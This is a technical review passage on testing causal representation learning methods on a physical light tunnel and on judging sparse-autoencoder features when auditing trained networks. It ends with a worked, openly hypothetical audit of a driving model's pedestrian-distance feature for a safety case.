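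Some researchers have deliberately broken assumptions in simulation. Träuble and colleagues (2021) trained disentanglement methods on images with correlated factors and found that the correlations carried over into the representations. Sliwa and colleagues (2022) found that a penalty based on independent mechanism analysis, which restricts how the factors may influence the observations, still helped when the mixing function violated the restriction to some degree.

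Testing a method on a physical instrument exposes it to violations of its assumptions that nobody thought to include in a simulation. If a computer sets the instrument's inputs, the true factors are also known.

### The light tunnel

*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) tests methods on a light tunnel, a long chamber with a lamp at one end, a camera, and two linear polarisers on rotating frames. The five control inputs are the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue LEDs ($R$, $G$ and $B$, each from 0 to 255) and the angles of the polarisers ($\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$). Besides the camera images, the tunnel records infrared and visible light at three positions, the current the lamp draws, and a noisy reading of each angle.

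The physics is simple. For each colour, the two polarisers together transmit the share

$$(T_p - T_c)\cos^2(\theta_1 - \theta_2) + T_c$$

of the light, where $T_p$ is the share that passes when the polarisers are parallel and $T_c$ the share that passes when they are at right angles. The squared cosine is Malus's law. $T_c$ differs between colours, so the image changes colour as well as brightness when the polarisers are nearly crossed.

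This formula makes the angles harder to recover than the colours. It depends only on the difference between the angles, so turning both polarisers by 10 degrees leaves the transmitted light unchanged. The light also changes very slowly when the polarisers are nearly aligned. With $T_c$ close to zero, increasing the difference from 0 to 5 degrees dims the image by 0.8%, compared with 17% for an increase from 45 to 50 degrees. Gamella and colleagues report that different inputs always give different images, so the individual angles must affect the image in some other way, perhaps through reflections from the rotating frames.

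The noise also violates the common assumption that observations equal $f(z)$ plus noise of a fixed size. The lamp controls its brightness by switching on and off 2,000 times a second. This flicker interacts with the camera and the sensors in complicated ways, and the sensors add errors of their own. The polarisers change the relative strength of these two noise sources. For example, if flicker changes the lamp's output by 2%, a pixel with a brightness of 200 changes by 4 units, but if the polarisers dim that pixel to 20, it changes by only 0.4.

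### Which assumptions the tunnel can test

The tunnel can test assumptions about the mixing function but not about the latent causal model, because the experimenters supply that model themselves. If a method requires linear causal relations with Gaussian noise, they use a computer program to draw the tunnel's five inputs from such a system, and any effect of red on green comes only from that program.

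Gamella and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such a simple system will probably fail on more complicated ones, but that success on it would not guarantee success elsewhere.

They also checked that the factors could be recovered from the images. A small network trained on 5,000 labelled images predicted the factors for 500 new images with an $R^2$ of 0.976 on the data for the first two trials below and 0.914 on the data for the third.

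As a control, they built a noise-free simulator that takes the same five inputs. Formulas produce the sensor readings, and a small neural network trained on 108,900 real images produces the simulated images. They then ran one method from each of three families on both real and simulated data, with five random seeds each.

### Contrastive learning from interventions

The first method, from *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, trains a network to distinguish unperturbed observations from those under each intervention. Gamella and colleagues met its assumptions about the causal model by drawing the inputs from a linear Gaussian system and intervening on one input at a time. Each intervention shifted the mean of its target. They collected 10,000 images from the unperturbed system and 10,000 under each of the five interventions.

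| Data | MCC | Errors in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Real images | 0.285 ± 0.054 | 7.6 ± 0.9 |
| Simulated images | 0.891 ± 0.005 | 2.0 ± 0.0 |

The last column counts missing and surplus arrows. Gamella and colleagues set the threshold for an arrow so that the estimated graph had the true number of arrows, which means every missing arrow comes with a surplus one. An error count of 2 therefore means one wrong arrow, and 7.6 means nearly four. Nobody could set the threshold this way without knowing the graph, so even the result on simulated images somewhat overstates how well the method would do in practice. An MCC of 0.891 also doesn't prove that the factors were cleanly separated, since codes that mix in half of another factor can score as high.

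The drop on real images is still very large, and tuning did not remove it. Gamella and colleagues tried 54 combinations of the learning rate and three other settings, and average scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.36.

They conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise in the mixing process. They suggest that it has to detect interventions in the latent space, which is a delicate statistical task, and that noise may leave it with too little power. This is plausible, but the two datasets also differ because the simulator smooths out fine details in the reflections from the polariser frames. Adding realistic noise to the simulated images would test the explanation directly. One could also photograph each setting 25 times and average the pictures, which would cut independent noise to a fifth and keep the reflections.

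Gamella and colleagues also found that the method failed unless the noise terms in the causal model had mean zero. Adding a constant to a factor in every environment and subtracting it inside the mixing function leaves all observations unchanged, and the theorem also allows the shifted mixing function. The theorem therefore cannot explain the failure, which must come from the implementation or the training.

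### Learning from several views

The second method compares several views and tries to recover the factors they share. Its theorem guarantees that the learned code is an invertible function of the shared factors, so the code contains all the information about them and nothing else. The theorem allows almost any smooth latent distribution, so Gamella and colleagues reused the inputs from the first trial and pooled all 60,000 observations.

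They paired the images with three other views. The first view contains the current and the first two pairs of light sensors, which depend on the three colours, so the method should recover $R$, $G$ and $B$ from that pairing. The second and third views each contain an angle sensor that depends on one polariser, so the method should recover $\theta_1$ from the second pairing and $\theta_2$ from the third. The table shows the $R^2$ for predicting each factor from the learned codes in one typical setting of their hyperparameter search, with the shared factors in bold.

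| Images paired with | $R$ | $G$ | $B$ | $\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current and light sensors | **0.81** | **0.71** | **0.88** | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| First angle sensor | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.13 | **0.38** | 0.11 |
| Second angle sensor | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.06 | **0.38** |

The method recovered the colours fairly well but not the angles. Simulated data did not help noticeably.

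The 0.64 for $\theta_2$ in the first row could be a leak or harmless. The inputs were causally related, so a code containing only the colours would still predict $\theta_2$ to some extent. Predicting $\theta_2$ from the true colours would show how much of the 0.64 comes from that relation.

The poor recovery of the angles is stranger, because the sensor's encoder receives a reading that is almost a linear function of the angle. Each score in the table is an average over two encoders, one per view. If the sensor's encoder had kept the angle perfectly and the image encoder had lost it completely, the average would have been 0.5. It was 0.38, so the sensor's encoder probably lost part of the angle too.

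Gamella and colleagues suspect that the angles affect the images too subtly for the image encoder to learn them. That could also explain why the sensor's encoder loses information about the angles. Training rewards agreement between the two encoders' codes, so there is no reward for keeping an angle in the sensor's code if the image encoder has not found it.

The network was capable of the task. When Gamella and colleagues trained the same image encoder with labels, it recovered the angles with an $R^2$ of 0.993, and the sensors' encoders reached 0.998. Two such encoders would agree almost perfectly, and the method's objective rewards that agreement. This suggests that training missed a good solution, but confirming it would require computing the full objective at the supervised encoders.

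### Learning from a sequence of interventions

The third method, CITRIS, learns from a time series in which the analyst knows which factor each intervention targeted. Unlike the first method, it explicitly allows noisy observations. Gamella and colleagues recorded 100,000 steps. At each step, they intervened with probability 0.7, setting one randomly chosen input to a random value. Between interventions, red and the first polariser followed random walks, green moved towards red, and blue moved towards green. The second polariser turned towards the first when blue exceeded red and away from it otherwise.

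CITRIS assigns a group of learned coordinates to each factor. In a good model, each group predicts its own factor with an $R^2$ near 1 and the other factors with an $R^2$ near 0.

| Data | Average $R^2$ from the factor's own group | Highest $R^2$ from another group |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.092 ± 0.056 | 0.620 ± 0.091 |
| Simulated | 0.120 ± 0.068 | 0.636 ± 0.107 |

Longer training, a different prior, the correct number of latent dimensions and a fixed assignment of coordinates to factors did not help. Gamella and colleagues skipped the original procedure's step of selecting the best model using the true factors, because a real user could not do this. They found no sign in the scores at intermediate stages that skipping this step caused the failure.

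The second column is less certain than the first. In the hyperparameter search, the same latent dimension, batch size and learning rate gave a score of 0.193 for a factor's own group and only 0.207 for the highest-scoring other group. The method failed either way, but it is unclear whether it put the factors in the wrong groups or lost most of the information about them.

### Misspecification or failed training?

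The three trials show how a simulated control helps with diagnosis, provided that a supervised network can recover the factors.

| Simulated control | Real data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | This system exposes no problem |
| Good | Poor | Something in the real data that the simulator omits |
| Poor | Poor | Training, the implementation, or a violation that both datasets share |
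| Poor | Good | The simulator has a fault of its own |

Contrastive learning belongs in the second row, so misspecification of the mixing process is the leading explanation. However, noise may either change which representation fits best, which more data would not fix, or only obscure the interventions, in which case the method could succeed with a larger sample. Testing the method at several sample sizes would distinguish these possibilities.

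CITRIS belongs in the third row, as does the multiview method for the angles. Real-world noise cannot be the main cause of these failures, because they also occurred without it. But the control doesn't prove that training caused them, since the simulated images also obey Malus's law and the angles are only faintly visible in them. For the multiview method, the supervised encoders make training the more likely cause. For CITRIS, the cause is still unknown. Gamella and colleagues suggest a simpler test with only the three colours as factors.

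They describe the failures on simulated data as a reproducibility problem. Network architectures, training procedures and preprocessing drastically affected some of the methods, but the ordinary hyperparameters they searched over did not. They used the original code as far as possible, got help from its authors, and first ran each method on synthetic data like that in its original paper. These precautions make a simple mistake less likely.

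### Responses and later tests

A few months later, Dingling Yao and Francesco Locatello, who helped develop the multiview method, introduced T-MEX with colleagues. In that paper, they cite the light tunnel study to support their criticism of $R^2$ and MCC. The criticism is relevant to the 0.64 for $\theta_2$, and T-MEX could help interpret that score by testing whether the code still depends on $\theta_2$ once the colours and $\theta_1$ are fixed. However, the criticism does not account for the low scores for the angles.

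Later researchers have used the tunnel for other tasks. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) fits regressions to the tunnel's images on top of a fixed, pretrained representation. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) uses the tunnel's measured variables to trace faults to their causes. When the true cause was visible, its method scored 88% and the best competitor scored 100%. When the cause was hidden, its method scored 87% and the best competitor scored 73%. The study used the tunnel's physical causal graph, with 38 variables and 57 arrows, so hiding a variable created a real hidden common cause. A future trial of representation learning could use the same graph to test assumptions about causal relations that no programmer had set.

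Many tests still rely on rendered scenes. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) uses *CausalVerse* because true factors are hard to obtain for real datasets. The benchmark has 24 scenes, each with 3 to about 100 causal variables, and users can change its causal graphs, domain labels and intervention histories to satisfy or violate a given assumption. Researchers can therefore use it to test the latent causal model, which they could not do in the tunnel trials, but it lacks the unplanned noise of a real instrument.

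*Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar comparison on a simulated robot arm with six joints and two cameras. The control satisfied every assumption of the theorem, including two different hard interventions on each joint. Training used no labels except for 1,000 labeled samples to calibrate the scale of each learned coordinate.

| Method | Mean squared error over six joints (rad²) |
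|---|---|
| Causal representation learning | 0.105 |
| Supervised, 1% of labels | 0.153 |
| Supervised, 5% of labels | 0.081 |
| Supervised, all labels | 0.006 |

This is a respectable result without labels, but substantial error can remain even when the assumptions hold. For the worst joint, the typical error was about 27 degrees, compared with 5 degrees for the fully supervised network. Part of the gap may come from the calibration, which was affine although the theorem allows a nonlinear distortion of each joint.

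Acartürk and colleagues then switched to videos that violated several assumptions at once. Successive frames were dependent, the interventions also moved other joints, and the representation had more dimensions than the arm has joints. To find where information was lost, they measured how well a nonlinear regression could predict the joints at each stage. With 32 dimensions, the $R^2$ was 0.77 after an initial compression of the images, 0.67 from the full representation, and 0.61 from the coordinates reserved for the joints. The largest drop, from a perfect 1 to 0.77, occurred in the initial compression, before the causal method began. Without the causal penalty, the $R^2$ was 0.77 from the full representation but only 0.23 from the reserved coordinates, so the penalty concentrated information about the joints in those coordinates.

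They describe the overall result as graceful degradation. However, the control and the video experiment used different objectives and scores, so comparing their results cannot show how much the violations reduced performance, let alone which mattered most.

### A protocol for testing a method

An assessor with access to a controllable system can combine the strengths of these studies.

1. Choose one assumption to test and satisfy all the others by design. On the light tunnel, this means drawing the inputs from the causal model that the theorem requires, applying the required interventions, and leaving only the mixing to the physical system. Check the physics for further violations, such as two settings that look nearly the same.

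2. Build a control that satisfies the chosen assumption too, with the same inputs, sample size and training settings. If the method fails on the control, solve that problem before interpreting the real result. If the control differs from the real system in several ways, add the differences one at a time. For the tunnel, this would require four datasets: with and without noise, each with and without detailed reflections.

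3. Train the method's own encoder with labels, on both the real and the simulated data, and score it on held-out observations. This gives a ceiling. If the ceiling is low, either the observations do not contain the factors or the encoder can't extract them, and no conclusion about the method follows. Measure the ceiling at each stage of a longer pipeline, as in the robot study.

4. Start the method from the supervised encoder and continue training without labels. Fit any decoder or other component first, with that encoder held fixed. If the objective is better there than at the end of ordinary runs, those runs failed to find a better solution. If training moves away and the objective improves, the objective prefers a wrong representation, because of misspecification or for one of the other reasons that affect near-optimal solutions. The labels serve only for diagnosis, so scores from these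 runs don't count as evidence that the method works unsupervised.

5. Repeat everything with at least five seeds and report the spread. Tune the real and simulated runs equally, and select models without using the true factors. Include a run on the method's original benchmark to catch installation errors. The cost can be modest: all the light tunnel experiments together took about 100 GPU hours.

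6. If the method fails only on the real data, repeat the trial with more observations. A score that keeps rising points to a shortage of data, while one that levels off far below the supervised ceiling points to misspecification, provided that step 4 has ruled out failed training.

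## Deciding what an audit of a trained model may claim

Auditors usually judge a network that somebody else trained. Suppose a developer says one internal variable of a driving model represents the distance to the nearest pedestrian. The auditor can read the network's activations (the numbers its units produce for each input) and has to decide how much of the developer's claim the evidence supports.

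### Why most theorems do not apply

Identifiability theorems describe what training a model on a particular objective produces. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that causal representation learning learns a representation from scratch, whereas interpretability looks for a simplified causal model inside an existing network. The driving network learned to copy human steering and braking, and no theorem shows that this objective separates the causes of an image. The closest result, Roeder and colleagues' theorem on softmax models, does not single out any direction in the last hidden layer.

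Many theorems also require interventions on the factors and knowledge of how many there are. Nobody knows how many factors a street scene has. An auditor can overwrite a network's activations, but that intervenes on the network rather than on the factors in the scene.

The concept may not be one of the generating factors. A simulator might place a pedestrian with two coordinates, $x$ along the road and $y$ across it, and compute the distance as $\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$. An encoder that recovered $x$ and $y$ perfectly would have no separate variable for distance, and a network that had one would count as mixing the factors.

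Interpretability researchers therefore tend to treat the activations as the observations, fit a second model to them, and ask instead whether that model's features are unique.

### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features twice?

The second model is often a sparse autoencoder. For an activation vector $h$, it computes a long, mostly zero code $z$ and a reconstruction $\hat h$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

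Each entry of $z$ is a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. ReLU versions penalise large codes, while TopK versions keep the $k$ largest entries and set the rest to zero.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 features on one layer of the language model Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. Paulo and Belrose paired the features one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared, and 30% in a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B. Even among nine autoencoders trained from different seeds, about 35%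 of the features in one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these had convincing explanations. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1, but its similarity to its partner in the other run was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not a list of what the model truly uses.

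Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, are more optimistic. They want researchers to report consistency routinely, and they measure it by the average cosine similarity of matched decoder directions. TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features reached 0.80 on Pythia-160M. This is well above the score of about 0.15 that random directions would get at this size, although Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest consistency. Mean similarity also varied widely, from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most frequent, which is a problem for an auditor who cares about rare situations.

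*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* has the most useful measure for auditing a single variable, the share of retrained autoencoders in which a given feature reappears. Across 96 seeds on GPT-2, this share averaged about 75%. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. With ten times as much training data, about 8% were still unstable. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the paper's matching rule ignores the encoder.

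The studies disagree about which design is most consistent. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU autoencoders more stable than TopK ones. *Unstable Features* reports the same, but with worse reconstruction for ReLU. Song and colleagues found the opposite, and report that their ReLU autoencoders had more features that are rarely active, which lower the average consistency. Such conflicts are common. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and found that differences in assumptions, objectives and settings make it hard to judge how well the method works.

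### What the uniqueness theorem requires

Song and colleagues explain the consistency of TopK autoencoders with an older theorem about sparse codes. Suppose that two different codes with at most $k$ active features never produce the same activation, that reconstruction is perfect, and that the data contain a certain set of

$$k\binom{F}{k}^2$$

codes, where $F$ is the number of features. Any two dictionaries that meet these conditions are then equal up to order and scale.

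For the GPT-2 autoencoders, with $F = 16{,}384$ and $k = 64$, this number is about $10^{363}$. Far fewer may be enough. In a simulation with 16 true features in eight dimensions and $k=3$, the formula gives 940,800 codes, but TopK autoencoders trained on only 50,000 samples matched the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97. (ReLU autoencoders scored 0.63, barely above the roughly 0.6 that random directions would score in so few dimensions.) The theorem also requires an autoencoder to explain all of the variance, so it does not cover the GPT-2 autoencoders, which explained 89%.

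The simulations also tested dictionaries of the wrong size. With twice as many learned features as true ones, the match with the truth was 0.95, but the match between runs was only 0.77. With a tenth as many learned features as true ones, the scores were 0.75 and 0.60 respectively. Agreement between runs was thus a conservative proxy for recovery, at least on data that were sparse combinations of fixed directions, but real activations may not have that structure.

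*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) separates the possible causes of disagreement. It proves that autoencoders trained on a random subset of the data and on all of it converge to the same features under four conditions: the autoencoders share an objective, their empirical losses converge to the same expected loss, training approaches the optimum, and the optimum is unique up to the order of the features. The last condition is identifiability, which the paper assumes and does not prove.

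In experiments on the language model Gemma-2-2B, autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as a reference trained on 500 million. Yet by Paulo and Belrose's criterion, a TopK variant shared only 2% of its features with the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Even these figures may overstate how much independent runs would agree, because the runs may have started from the same initial weights. In two of the three matched pairs shown in the paper, the feature has the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely otherwise.

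These checks are needed even when a feature has a plausible explanation. *Unstable Features* includes a control in which the autoencoders were trained on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic explanations of the autoencoders' features could still score highly, but a much smaller share of the features was stable.

### Steering known concepts

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, change the data so that a guarantee becomes possible. They take pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts and train the autoencoder on the difference between the two activation vectors. Concepts that never change within a pair cancel out, so the method has to account only for those that do. Their theorem recovers these up to order and scale if:

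1. activations are a linear function of the concepts;
2. the changing concepts have linearly independent directions, so there are no more of them than activation dimensions;
3. the observed changes span all the changing concepts;
4. for every concept, the pairs that leave it alone together change all the others, and the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

Many concepts may change at once within a pair. With three concepts, it is enough if some pairs change the first and second, some the first and third, and some the second and third. Each decoder column is then a steering vector, which an experimenter can add to an activation to change one concept. The theorem also assumes that the analyst knows how many concepts change across all pairs and how many change per pair on average.

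The table gives the MCC with labelled concepts for Gemma-2-2B.

| Data | Shift autoencoder | Best ordinary autoencoder | Supervised linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs, two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The advantage is large on the constructed word pairs and mostly small on real text, where the assumptions are less likely to hold. Even the word pairs do not meet the fourth condition exactly, because a change from English to French is discrete rather than continuous. An auditor who already knows which concept to look for and has labels for it should start with a probe.

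Mueller and colleagues tested whether features that look well separated can also be steered separately. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Autoencoders on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B did well on disentanglement, in that most features were sensitive to only one concept. But each concept was spread over many features, and a probe generally needed about ten of them to reach its full accuracy.

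They then set the best feature for each concept to five times its maximum activation and measured the effect on every concept at the last layer. Their selectivity score divides the intended effect by the sum of the effects on other concepts. Its average ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across designs, models and levels of correlation, so the side effects totalled between 1.2 and 4 times the intended effect. The shift autoencoders averaged only 0.29 to 0.50 despite their theorem, which concerns the layer where the autoencoder sits. Later layers can spread a clean change to other concepts. An intervention this large may also push the network outside its normal range.

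The effect of steering two features at once was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98. But two features that don't interact can still each change several concepts, so an auditor has to measure these side effects directly.

### Claims about groups of variables

Evidence that cannot separate individual variables may still support a claim about a group of them. *Unstable Features* gives an example from a simulation with 100 true features, 20 of which lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. A learned feature in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, but the plane was much more reproducible.

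Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions*, work out which groups of variables one can recover when interventions target several variables at once. They assume pairs of observations from before and after a random, unlabelled perfect intervention, a smooth invertible mixing function, smooth mechanisms with continuous noise, and faithfulness. An intervention can affect only its targets and the variables downstream of them. Each intervention therefore divides the variables into those that may change and those that stay fixed, and two variables belong to the same group if they fall on the same side of every such division.

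The paper's example has five variables, and the interventions target {3}, {3, 4} and {4, 5}. The first two leave variables 1, 2 and 5 fixed, and the third leaves only 1 and 2 fixed. Grouping the variables by which interventions leave them fixed gives {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5}. The theorem recovers these three groups and the causal graph among them. Variable 5 has its own group although no intervention targeted it alone. Variables 3 and 4 stay together, even though one intervention targeted only variable 3, because variable 4 is downstream of it. A second theorem isolates variable 3 if it is one-dimensional, but doesn't recover its causal relation to variable 4.

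A coarser model also needs a list of the interventions it covers. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) replaces an object's mass, velocity and height with its kinetic and potential energy. Changing the mass changes both energies at once, so the coarser model makes sense only if it excludes interventions on mass.

### An imagined audit

The driving model takes camera images and outputs steering and braking. The auditor has its weights, recorded drives with laser-measured distances, and a simulator that can redraw a scene with one change. The developer points to a sparse autoencoder feature with activation $a$. The measurements below are invented, but the geometry is real. On held-out drives, $a$ predicts the logarithm of the distance with an $R^2$ of 0.99.

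This is less impressive than it sounds, because a feature that tracked only apparent height could also reach an $R^2$ of 0.99. A person of height $H$ at distance $d$ has an apparent height proportional to $H/d$. If adults average 1.7 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1, and distances are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 5 to 50 metres, the logarithms of distance and apparent height have a correlation of −0.996. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that, without further assumptions, reconstruction cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together. The difference between distance and apparent height matters on the road, because a child 1.1 metres tall standing 10 metres away looks as tall as an average adult at 15.5 metres.

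The fourth condition of Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues suggests that the right experiment is to find pairs in which one quantity changes and the other does not. Moving an adult from 10 to 20 metres raises $a$ by 1.00. Replacing the adult at 10 metres with a child raises it by 0.31. With that replacement, a pure distance variable would not change, and a pure apparent-height variable would rise by 0.63. The feature is about halfway between them, and it has the same value for a child at 10 metres as for an adult at 12.4 metres.

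Next, the auditor tests whether the network uses the feature. The image shows a pedestrian at 20 metres, but the auditor overwrites $a$ with its usual value for 10 metres. Braking increases by 80% as much as it does when the pedestrian really is at 10 metres, and steering hardly changes. A random change of the same size has 3% of the effect on braking.

Finally, the auditor trains ten new autoencoders on the same network. All ten contain a matching feature, and its response to the child lies between 0.25 and 0.37. With only ten runs, the true reappearance rate could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. Retraining the autoencoder is enough for a claim about this network, but a claim about the developer's next version would require testing that version.

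The auditor then records each assumption:

| Assumption | Status | Evidence | What fails if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance is one of the factors that generate the image | False | The simulator computes it from two coordinates | Theorems about recovering factors imply no distance variable |
| Distance varies separately from apparent height | True in the simulator, barely true on the drives | Child and adult at equal distance; correlation of −0.996 | Good predictions cannot tell the two apart |
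| Each redrawn scene changes only the intended factor | Partly tested | Comparison of scene files, shadows and hidden objects | The feature may be reacting to a shadow |
| $a$ is linear in log distance | Supported from 5 to 30 metres | A curved fit predicts no better in that range | Overwriting $a$ has unpredictable effects farther away |
| The dictionary has the right number of features | Unknown | The feature survives at half and double the size | Distance may be split over several features |
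| Reconstruction is exact | False | 11% of the variance is missing | The uniqueness theorem does not apply |
| The network treats simulated and real images alike | Cannot be confirmed for all roads | 40 staged scenes on a test track agree | No simulator result carries over to the road |

If the simulator could move pedestrians but not change their height, the auditor could not separate distance from apparent height and should make claims only about the two together.

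### Guarantees in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. People can reasonably disagree about whether a safety case should include an identifiability guarantee that rests on untestable assumptions.

One argument in favour is that every safety case has such premises, for instance that future roads will resemble the test roads. A theorem at least lists its premises, so reviewers can challenge them and notice when a new camera or city undermines one. It also shows which data to collect, as it did with the child and the adult. The alternative may be worse. Song and colleagues argue that many uses of autoencoder features already assume consistency without checking it, and that safety verification needs a measured standard.

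One argument against relying on identifiability theorems in an audit is that many of them don't bound the error that results when a premise is slightly false, so engineers can't size a safety margin for it. Readers may also trust a "proved" result more than its premises justify. The danger is greatest when an audit claims that something is absent. Paulo and Belrose describe the hope that researchers could list all of a model's features and so check that it will never lie. An autoencoder that misses different features with every seed can't support such a check. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues themselves warn against overclaiming safety based on steering methods.

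The objections are stronger when the safety argument depends on the guarantee. A reviewer can test this by removing the guarantee and asking whether the remaining evidence still justifies deployment. If it does, the audit can still state the guarantee as conditional on its premises, which should be listed with it. Otherwise, the safety argument depends on premises that nobody has checked. The guarantee would deserve more weight if a premise held by design and there were a bound on the error from small violations.

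In either case, the auditor should say which of four claims the evidence supports. The claims are not cumulative, since a feature can respond to interventions and still vary with the random seed.

1. Predictive of the concept. This requires held-out data and a comparison with simpler explanations. The audit supports it for traffic like that on the recorded drives, where nearly all pedestrians were adults.
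2. Stable across retraining. This requires several seeds and a statement of what was retrained. The audit supports it for the autoencoder but has not tested it for the driving network.
3. Responsive to interventions. The variable must respond when the concept changes in the scene, the behaviour must respond when the variable changes, and the auditor must report side effects in both tests. The audit supports this in simulation from 5 to 30 metres, with a known error for short pedestrians.
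4. Identified under stated assumptions. This requires a theorem that covers the method actually used, with no premise known to be false. The audit does not support it, because distance is not a generating factor and reconstruction is not exact.

The developer therefore has to replace the claim that the variable "stands for distance" with a narrower one: in simulation, from 5 to 30 metres, the variable tracks distance and strongly influences braking, but it places a child 1.1 metres tall about 24% too far away.
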